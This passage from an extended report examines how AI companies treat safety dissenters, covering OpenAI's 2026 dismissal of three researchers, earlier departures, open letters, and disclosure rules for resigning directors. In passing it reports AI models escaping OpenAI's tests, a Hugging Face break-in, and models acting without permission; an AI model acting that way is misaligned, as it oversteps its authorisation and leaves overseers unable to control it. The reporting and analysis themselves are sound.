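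Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help analyse the records of the break-in. He denies giving The Information any confidential information. The security officers found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

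| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | What the researcher acknowledges | What OpenAI has said on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to Greenblatt on Signal as well as on OpenAI's own Slack | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | Sending Greenblatt a proposal, with secrets removed and, he says, with permission to speak to him | The same |
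| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | Opening one sensitive email by mistake, which she says she reported within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

The reasons in the table come from the researchers. Korbak said that he got nothing in writing, that nobody told him which of his statements to METR was wrong, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni attributed the firings to the researchers putting safety before the company's near-term interests. All three deny ever giving confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company.

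On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. On 7 October, a research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. After the three researchers published their letter on 8 October, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The research leaders did not say what the breach was.

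The letter went to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. It contains the researchers' denials and their requests that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers, including by setting clear rules for that contact. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations, but this does not help establish why it dismissed the researchers.

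### Was the stated reason the real one?

OpenAI's leaders knew about the dissent. In a Slack channel that included Pachocki, Balesni had posted a proposal by Greenblatt for keeping models' reasoning readable. Balesni said he had also discussed his own version with a director and a senior executive. But the leaders also knew about hundreds of other critics who had signed the petition. It would be more useful to know who decided to dismiss these three and who first suggested investigating them.

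The timing fits dismissal for either dissent or a suspected leak. METR had published its findings about a month earlier, and in his last week Balesni was still questioning how OpenAI treated assessors. He asked colleagues why METR and others had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them access like an employee's, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But the leak inquiry was already under way by then, and finding a suspected leak, examining phones and dismissing people a week later is the order one would expect if the leak were OpenAI's real concern.

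The inquiry could also have led to safety researchers without anyone wanting to punish dissent. If investigators suspected Greenblatt, they would naturally look at whoever talked to him most, and those people worked on safety. This makes it less suspicious that all three were critics, but it does not explain why OpenAI then dismissed them.

Podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and different for each person, although OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). The reasons could differ without being inconsistent, because an inquiry into one leak can turn up separate offences. OpenAI's general explanation has also stayed the same since the first day. The company said that the three had each broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with the outside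 evaluators (NPR report, in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

Wang's case is harder for OpenAI to explain. She says the company told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she says she asked for its removal nearly a year earlier. She denies sharing what she read. If the access was not a problem, as a spokeswoman now says, either Wang has left something out of her account or OpenAI had another reason. The three also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They called the rumour a mistaken assumption and said nobody had raised it with them.

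There is too little evidence about how OpenAI treats comparable employees. The company says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice across Silicon Valley. An investigator would want to know how many other employees had used Signal to discuss work with outsiders, and what happened to those who were talking to a supplier or an investor. OpenAI did not dismiss the other signatories of the petition, which suggests that signing it was not enough to get someone dismissed. This is weaker evidence about how the company treats people who press their criticism as persistently as these three did.

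Whether dismissal was proportionate depends on what was in the messages. OpenAI had good reason to guard the design of its models. Even Anthropic, which has agreed to let METR staff see a great deal, tells employees not to discuss model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. If one of the three had described Astra's design to Greenblatt, many employers would have dismissed that person at once. If the offence was only using the wrong app for permitted conversations, a warning would have been enough, especially as the three say OpenAI was working out its policies for the METR investigation as it went along. OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, but it has not said whether it warned any of them before September.

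Signal removes disappearing messages from both people's phones, so OpenAI may have been unable to rule out a leak, and a security team could reasonably find that alarming. But distrust over missing messages is a much weaker ground for dismissal than evidence of a leak, and OpenAI's public statements do not make clear which ground it had.

OpenAI may also have made a mistake without meaning to punish anyone. Balesni said part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A court looking only for pretext might then clear the company, even though OpenAI would have lost three safety researchers without good reason.

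On the public evidence, OpenAI probably investigated these people in September because of the leak inquiry. The inquiry alone does not justify dismissing them, and it does not rule out that their criticism made leaders more willing to believe they had done something wrong.

### The records that would settle it

The most important evidence is the investigators' report, if one exists, and any evidence of the undisclosed breach of trust. Next are any messages in which the people responsible for the dismissals discussed the three before The Information published its article. The company's case would be seriously weakened if somebody had already been looking for a way to remove them. If the report shows that one of the three passed on a protected design, that would seriously weaken that person's case.

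The rules that applied at the time also matter. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he kept his managers informed. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. The terms of any written permission would show whether either of them exceeded it. An investigator should judge each person separately, because a serious leak by one would not justify dismissing the other two.

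OpenAI has said that it generally keeps employment matters private. It could still send each researcher the specific allegations, and Balesni has publicly invited it to. If all three agreed to let an independent lawyer see their files, their privacy would no longer be a reason to withhold them, and the lawyer could report a conclusion without revealing technical secrets.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman for the same information in a letter on 29 October: what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the members also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November. No reply appears to be public, and individual members of Congress cannot compel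 one.

None of the three appears to have sued. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and over a culture that put growth before safety. The state may obtain internal records in that case, and some could show how managers treated people who objected.

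### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. The company accused him of leaking. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

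Most of the details come from Aschenbrenner's podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some board members. He said the leadership was angry and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

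The document OpenAI called a leak was a separate one, about how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aschenbrenner said he had checked it for sensitive material before asking the outsiders for comments, and that sharing ideas this way was common at the company. When he asked what had been confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said somebody told him explicitly that the security memo was why the company was dismissing him rather than just warning him again.

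If that conversation took place as he remembers it, it was close to an admission that OpenAI would not have dismissed him without the memo, even if the alleged leak was a real offence. OpenAI said that the security concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Neither side has published the warning or a record of the final meeting, so the public has to weigh his detailed account against OpenAI's general denial.

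Other employees had warned managers and the board about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to UA.News in *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which cites an NDTV story based on five sources. If those employees kept their jobs after approaching the board, that would help OpenAI's case, unless they had also shared documents with outsiders, in which case it would help his.

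thezvi observed that OpenAI looked worse after Aschenbrenner described the specific reasons it had given him, and wondered whether that experience had affected the 2026 case. It may have taught the company to say less. A company with a weak case would prefer to keep its reasons vague, but so might one with a good case and cautious lawyers, so silence is poor evidence either way.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

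Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and why, set out conditions, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google could not meet them. She also emailed an internal group to complain about how Google treated women and minorities.

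Google replied in early December that it accepted her resignation, with immediate effect. Gebru said she had been fired and had not resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that she had submitted it a day before the deadline, although the company asked for two weeks' notice. Colleagues answered that reviewers normally checked papers for sensitive information, not missing references, and often approved late submissions. If they were right, Google had enforced its rules more strictly against her than against others.

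Unlike Korbak, Gebru got a reason in writing. Google told her that parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. That email was a complaint about the company, so the alleged misconduct and the dissent were the same act. An investigator would have to decide whether Google objected to the tone or to the complaint, for instance by looking at how it had treated managers who sent equally angry emails about something else.

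Mitchell then searched her own work messages with an automated script for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

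Taking files in bulk is a more concrete offence than sending messages that no longer exist, and Google might well have dismissed anyone who did it. But employees who expect a dispute often want copies of the evidence, and gathering them can give the company its best reason to dismiss them. A company that wants fewer employees to copy files needs to give them a safe way to preserve records, such as a lawyer outside their management line who can prevent the relevant emails from being deleted.

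Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff that Gebru's departure had led some of them to question their place at the company, and promised a review. Google later changed some of its procedures but did not publish the findings. In all these disputes at Google and OpenAI, the company cited conduct or the handling of information, while the dissenter attributed the departure to the concern they had raised, and outsiders never saw the full record. This pattern does not prove that the companies retaliated. People who challenge their employers about AI often work with sensitive documents and talk to outsiders, so they have more chances to break rules on conduct and information, and disputes in which the company quietly gave way would not have made the news.

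### How often do people suffer for speaking up?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the securities regulator did. Of the cases where the employee's name was known, 82% involved a claim that the company had dismissed the person, pushed them out or significantly changed their job as a result.

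This is worrying, but it does not mean that 82% of people who raise a concern suffer for it. The percentage is based on the allegations of a few dozen people at most. The study covered frauds large enough to become public, so the data leave out anyone who told a manager about a problem and saw it fixed. Companies caught in a fraud also shed many employees who exposed nothing. And a fraud usually breaks a known law, whereas a dispute about whether a model is safe may involve no wrongdoing.

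Surveys reach people whose cases never became public, but their results are erratic. The *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2021), by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% three years before. Workplaces are very unlikely to have changed that much, so some of the rise may be due to how the survey asked the question or who answered it. The survey also counts whatever respondents regarded as retaliation, from dismissal to being snubbed.

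There is no comparable figure for AI developers. A useful one could come from a study that tracked pay, promotions and departures for a few years among employees who had raised safety concerns and colleagues in similar jobs who had not. The companies have the data to do this and could let an outsider check the result.

### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Colleagues of a dismissed critic usually know less than an investigator would, and they have to decide immediately whether to keep raising concerns. Suppose, to take an invented example, that an OpenAI engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the company retaliated, and that a company willing to retaliate would dismiss one in ten of the people who asked awkward questions. The engineer's own risk of being dismissed for asking is then 2%. With $2 million in shares still to earn, the expected loss from asking is $40,000,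 while most of the benefit goes to other people. An engineer who believes the company is probably innocent could therefore still sensibly keep quiet.

Unclear rules make this worse. If staff know that OpenAI dismissed somebody for sending a model's design to a stranger, they can avoid doing that and keep arguing. If they hear only about a breach of trust, they may avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including talking frankly to METR. Korbak and colleagues wrote that everyone at OpenAI was left guessing where the line was.

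The evidence that staff have gone quiet is still mostly second-hand. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang feared that staff would be too frightened to tell assessors what was really going on. Both have a stake in the matter, and people who keep quiet are hard to count. But OpenAI should not need proof of a lasting effect before acting, since staff may keep quiet even if their fear is mistaken.

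OpenAI could take some simple steps towards repair. It could publish the rules for contact with outside safety organisations, including which apps staff may use, what they must not share and who can give permission. It could promise not to punish anyone for using an unapproved app before the rules were published, unless they passed on protected information. It could also tell staff which written rule each dismissed person broke, without revealing the secret or the private details.

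thezvi argues that statements of support for open debate are worth little because any company would make them, so OpenAI has to do something costly that a company hostile to dissent would not do. Promoting a persistent critic on merit would be one such signal. Letting an independent lawyer review the three dismissals would be a better one, because the company would be risking an unfavourable answer.

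A company could require an independent review before it dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern within the past year. The reviewer should not report to the executives whom the person criticised, and should see the evidence, hear the employee's reply and check how the company treated others who broke the same rule. If leaks are a real risk, the company can cut off the person's access the same day and keep paying them until the review ends. The review might take two or three weeks, but that delay is much less harmful than losing a safety researcher by mistake.

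Managers may worry that poor performers would raise a concern just to protect themselves. The company could still dismiss them after a review, which would be short if their file already documented the poor work. The board's safety committee could then receive the reviewer's conclusion, along with a yearly count of people dismissed for mishandling information and how many of them had previously raised concerns. At OpenAI, the three researchers sent their letter to the board's safety committee, but the public replies have come from research leaders and spokespeople.

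## Staying, resigning or going public after losing the argument

Most people who lose an argument about safety keep their jobs and can help carry out the decision, keep arguing internally, criticise it publicly while still working there, or leave. Some leave quietly, some announce their reasons, and a few start a competitor.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, stops people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives complaints time to work.

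### What leaving does to the argument inside

Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it might leave. An executive might think that delaying a release would cost $10 million and losing the head of testing would cost $30 million. If the executive sees a 20% chance that the head of testing will resign over the release, ignoring the objection has an expected cost of $6 million, less than the delay. At 50%, the expected cost is $15 million, and the delay is cheaper. The evidence about the model is the same in both cases, so a threat to leave can change the decision whether or not the objection is sound.

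A threat to resign also has to be believable. It helps to have another job to go to, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft in 2023. Someone who has threatened to leave twice before and stayed will have less effect.

Someone who has resigned can no longer use the threat of resigning. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have complained most effectively. If four people on a review team of ten each have a 50% chance of objecting to a weak test and the other six never object, the chance that somebody objects is 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). If three of the four resign and people who never object replace them, it falls to 50%. Colleagues with private doubts are then less likely to have an ally, and a single ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments.

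Hirschman argued that nobody can completely leave an organisation whose work affects everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among the people the public school educates. A researcher who quits an AI developer still lives with whatever it builds, so the choice is between arguing from inside and from outside. Hirschman warned that people in this position can talk themselves into staying too long, because the worse the organisation gets, the more it seems to need them.

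### Disagree and commit

Many technology companies ask their staff to "disagree and commit", which means arguing before a decision and then helping it succeed even if they lose. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave an example in his 2016 shareholder letter. He doubted a series that Amazon's studio wanted to make, told the team so, and approved it without making them convince him. The rule saves time and gives the decision a fair test, since a plan can fail simply because its opponents did not try.

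But if a series flops, Amazon loses some money and can cancel the show. Bezos had told shareholders a year earlier that decisions a company cannot reverse need slower, more careful deliberation. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published. Committing to a gamble is also easier to justify when the people who might lose have agreed to it, and Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's tests went ahead.

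Committing to a decision one opposed makes sense only once the people who decide have heard the objection. The senior officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch did not know that engineers had opposed it.

Someone who commits to a decision they opposed owes the company honest work and should not quietly drag out a task to delay a release. But they do not have to pretend to agree, and they should refuse to sign a safety report they believe is false or to withhold test results from directors. Before starting the work, they can also ask which result would reopen the decision. If that result turns up and managers refuse to look at it, the managers have broken their side of the agreement.

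Deciding what to do is harder after losing the same argument over five releases in a row. Each decision may have been tolerable, but by then the disagreement is about how the company works, and agreeing to support one release does not settle that disagreement.

### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei was a key figure in building OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. The usual explanation is that they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. Keach Hagey, Sam Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence for this, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

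Hagey also found a power struggle in which Amodei tried to limit Greg Brockman's influence over the language models. Amodei felt overlooked, for example when colleagues left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. The two men had also argued on principle about whether OpenAI might one day sell artificial general intelligence to governments or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable, but Brockman did not. The personal grievances do not make the safety concerns insincere, but they make it hard to tell whether the concerns alone would have led the group to leave.

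Leaving let the founders write their own rules, including the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and competition has put pressure on those rules. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its scaling policy that it had been prepared to keep regardless of what other developers did. OpenAI lost a group of cautious senior people three years before its directors looked for support among the staff and found very little.

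Whether founding Anthropic made AI safer overall depends mostly on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without it, which nobody can know. Future dissenters should be more sceptical of leaving to start a rival developer than Anthropic's founders were, because several developers now have leaders who believe they are the responsible ones.

### Jan Leike and the team he left

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and he said that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received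 the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it.

OpenAI then split up the team and merged it into others, as Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team at the time, recorded in *Openness on OpenAI*. More safety researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had gone, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

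These numbers support the objection that resignations leave a developer with fewer careful people. They do not prove that Leike's departure caused the others, since the whole team had seen the same problems and had just lost both its leaders. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued to work on safety there.

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after Leike's public criticism. The timing suggests that the criticism played a part, but the board had already announced in March that it would create more committees. The committee was at first a weak answer to a complaint about management, because Altman was a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter became chair.

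### Jacob Coxon's missing shares

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his managers there and considered moving to a safety job, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race." He resigned publicly on 8 September.

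Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his argument that a private company should not launch such a gamble, and his suggestion that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. He also urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

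Readers of such announcements often suspect the author's motives. The Chinese news site iFeng described online reactions to a later resignation from OpenAI. One commenter joked about people who discover their principles once they have made enough money. Another proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out.

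Coxon's criticism is less open than most to doubts about financial motives. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He still has shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, and the slowdown he wants would probably lower their value. He may have gained in other ways, such as fame. It is still sensible to ask about a critic's shares, because a person who gives up money for a belief probably holds it sincerely, even if they are wrong. Someone who leaves after selling has given weaker evidence of sincerity.

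The complaint that departing researchers are too vague is stronger. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" when he left in February 2026, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that he did not specify why he was leaving. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race end up cutting corners. His claim that neither company was "acting responsibly" was therefore mainly a judgement about the race, which outsiders can assess almost as well as he can.

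People who leave cannot always be specific, because they have promised to keep company secrets and may have signed contracts that restrict criticism. But they can usually describe the decision they objected to, the argument they made and the answer they got without revealing how a model works. Coxon's account would have been more useful if he had said what his managers at Anthropic told him.

### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

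David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He argued that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and that this method is too dangerous for more capable models.

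He proposed that AI companies draw more on safety experts from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use several independent safeguards so that one failure does not cause a disaster. He also said that before developers build significantly more capable models, they need new science to ensure that those models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes both proposals.

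Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. "Disagree and commit" stops working in a case like his, because he objected to the pace and method behind every launch and had no single decision to reopen.

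OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved days earlier, is a fair example. OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, but it had started both before Robinson left. His departure has had no clear effect so far, but OpenAI lost someone who knew where its safety reports were weak, and his successor will probably find it harder to challenge a launch team.

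### Critics who keep their jobs

Coxon's resignation led some of his former colleagues to speak up while staying. Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and added that he believed the company was trying its best. Samuel Marks, another safety research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers are generally more worried, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Like Coxon, he thought developers continue partly because of the race, but he also mentioned commercial reasons. He stays because he hopes his research will make a catastrophe less likely.

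Hirschman mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, but here one person's exit strengthened other people's voice. Hubinger's and Marks's statements may also have been more valuable than the resignation, because both work on the problem they said was unsolved and neither could easily be dismissed as a disgruntled former employee.

Anthropic had not responded officially to Coxon's resignation when The Next Web covered it, and there is no public sign that it punished Hubinger or Marks. That is to its credit, but their criticism was easy to tolerate because Anthropic's chief executive has warned about the same dangers for years and Hubinger said the risk from current models was low. It would be harder to tolerate a manager who publicly said that a particular Anthropic model, due out the next week, was unsafe. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak had also written that he was happy he could criticise the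 company, and OpenAI later dismissed him for what it called mishandling sensitive information.

Some people find staying harder to defend than leaving. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, complained that Anthropic's staff believe they are building something that could kill everyone and have no interest in stopping. Marks's post contradicts the claim about stopping, since he wants the whole industry to slow down. But Newport is right that a general slowdown is not the only option. He wants developers to stop working on one dangerous kind of system, agents that have hacking tools and run for days without supervision, and he thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so. That seems optimistic, because customers increasingly want agents that can work unsupervised for long periods. Even so, Anthropic could restrict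 hacking tools without waiting for its rivals, and its safety staff could press for that from inside.

Staying is easiest to justify when a person can name something they have changed or have a realistic chance of changing within the next year. Hirschman warned about justifying it with a vague hope of being useful later.

### More than a thousand signatures

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company was under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI progress.

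The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and there were 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison quoted the letter.

Acting together solves some of the problems of resigning alone. Nobody has to give up a job, the company cannot easily punish hundreds of people, and each signer learns how many colleagues agree. Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would help create this common knowledge. The ten engineers in the earlier example lack it. They would all prefer to delay a launch, but each expects the others to carry on.

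The organisers attracted so many people, however, by asking for very little. As Mowshowitz pointed out, signers supported preparing for a possible slowdown but did not have to agree that one was needed yet, or on how great the danger was. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Because a chief executive signed it, the letter is better described as a complaint by people at all levels about the competition they are in than as dissent from their companies.

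This makes the letter a poor guide to how companies treat critics, but it may have made the request more effective. On the day the letter appeared, Altman said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). He connected this with the models that had escaped from OpenAI's tests, so the Hugging Face break-in explains his statement at least as well as the signatures do. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter. But both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had acted without permission, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributed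 OpenAI's pause to the break-in. Nolan also reported that on 28 August, a month after endorsing the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### Did the warnings change anything?

Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. Leike's had 6.1 million, although he was much more senior and made a similar charge. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) argued that the main difference was timing. Polls show that most Americans turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September politicians of both parties were looking for ways to restrain the industry. Sharma's warning, which reached about a million people, came just as opinion was turning.

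Lichtenberg also cited Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence about whether he was right.

Several things happened soon after his post, but most have other explanations:

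| What happened in 2026 | Reason to credit Coxon | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives called for slower development in September | The calls came within days of his post | Amodei had signed the July letter, and Pachocki had called for slowing down two days before Coxon resigned |
| Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill | They did so a week after his post | They already had a bill, and Congress was worried about the break-in |
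| New York City's council held a hearing on AI | The council's speaker asked him to testify | The city was already considering rules for AI |

Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system and that a proposed "kill switch" would not be enough in the long run (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives to the hearing after the speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them.

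Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described the senators' push for a vote. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, partly about the Hugging Face break-in, ended without agreement on what to do next. By then the White House had obtained a "morally binding" safety pledge from the biggest companies, but Blumenthal objected that they could stop considering themselves bound by it.

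Coxon probably made it easier for chief executives and politicians to say publicly what some of them already thought. The break-in probably changed companies' behavior more, because it gave them a particular failure to fix. Dissenters can learn from Coxon's timing. Leike had the stronger position and the more specific complaint, but Coxon spoke when people had just seen an example of what he was warning about.

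### When a director resigns

A director who resigns gives up a vote, the right to see company records and the chance to question managers. If a seven-seat board splits 4–3 and one of the three resigns, the majority leads 4–2. The successor may be less likely to dissent, although at Anthropic the directors or trustees responsible for filling a trust-elected seat can look for someone who shares the departing director's views.

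A director of a listed company who resigns over a disagreement can make it public. In the US, Item 5.02 of Form 8-K gives the company four business days to describe the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about it. The rule also covers directors who refuse to stand for re-election because of a disagreement. The company must give the director a copy of its description by the day it files. If the director disputes the description in writing, the company must file that reply within two business days of receiving it.

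The rule applies only if executives know about the disagreement, so a director who resigns "for personal reasons" to avoid a fuss lets the company report the departure without explaining it. A director who wants investors to know the reason should state it in the resignation letter but leave out technical secrets, because the duty of confidentiality continues after they leave.

Hewlett-Packard interpreted the rule narrowly. In May 2006 Tom Perkins resigned from its board in anger at how the company had investigated leaks by directors. Hewlett-Packard reported his departure but gave no reason, because it had decided that he disagreed only with the chair, Patricia Dunn. After Perkins pressed for a correction, the company disclosed the reason in September, and the public learned that its investigators had obtained people's phone records by impersonating them. Dunn left the board that month,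 and Congress held hearings. In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company should have disclosed the disagreement when Perkins resigned.

Perkins achieved far more by leaving than he had by objecting in the meeting, but he was wealthy and well known, and he kept pressing for months. The investigation had also involved conduct that looked plainly wrong to outsiders. A director who resigned because a safety test was too weak would have to explain a technical judgement to investors, who might care more about the delay.

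The rule covers Anthropic but not OpenAI, whose shares are not publicly traded. OpenAI would therefore not have to tell the public why a director had left. A director who resigned over safety could still write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, with legal advice about what to include.

At Anthropic, the rule also gives leverage to directors who have not resigned. If a director tells the chair that they will resign over a particular release and put the reason in writing, the other directors know that investors could read the letter within a week. The threat works only if the director means it, but a director who carries it out cannot vote on the next release.

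## Protecting dissenters through contracts, law and outside assessors

An employee who warns people about a dangerous model can lose their job and shares, and can be sued over company secrets. Contracts that leave staff free to criticise the company reduce these risks, as do whistleblower laws and agreements that bring in outside assessors. All three have improved since 2024, but they still work badly for someone whose employer is about to do something dangerous but legal.

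### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to be sure of keeping their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement lasted for life and barred them from revealing that it existed. They generally had 60 days to sign. If they refused, OpenAI's documents allowed the company to cancel the equity or exclude them from the sales at which staff turn it into cash.

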